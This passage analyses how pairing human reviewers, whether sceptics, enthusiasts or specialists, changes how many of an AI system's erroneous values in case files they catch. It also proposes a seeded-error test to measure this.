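In Beck's data, sceptics caught roughly 70% of wrong values and enthusiasts roughly 63%. If the misses of two sceptics correlate at 0.5, the pair catches 80.5%. A sceptic and an enthusiast would beat this only if their misses correlated at less than about 0.38. Beck and colleagues measured how individuals performed, not whether sceptics and enthusiasts missed different values, so their results don't show whether a mixed pair would catch more.

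The office could test pairings by having all twenty officials separately review the same seeded errors. If ten are sceptics and ten are enthusiasts, it could compare the combined results of 100 mixed pairs with those of 90 same-type pairs, without anyone having to work together. The pairs share members, so they provide less evidence than 190 separate pairs would, but the exercise requires no more reviewing than testing the officials individually.

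Differences in knowledge are a better reason to pair people. Suppose half of the AI's errors concern self-employed income and half concern disability, and each specialist catches 90% of errors in her own field and 30% in the other. Every official then catches 60% overall. If their misses are independent within each field, two specialists in the same field together catch 75% of errors, while one from each field catches 93%. However, sending each file to the right specialist would catch 90% with one reading per file instead of two. The office should therefore use mixed pairs only for files where it can't tell in advance which kind of error to expect.
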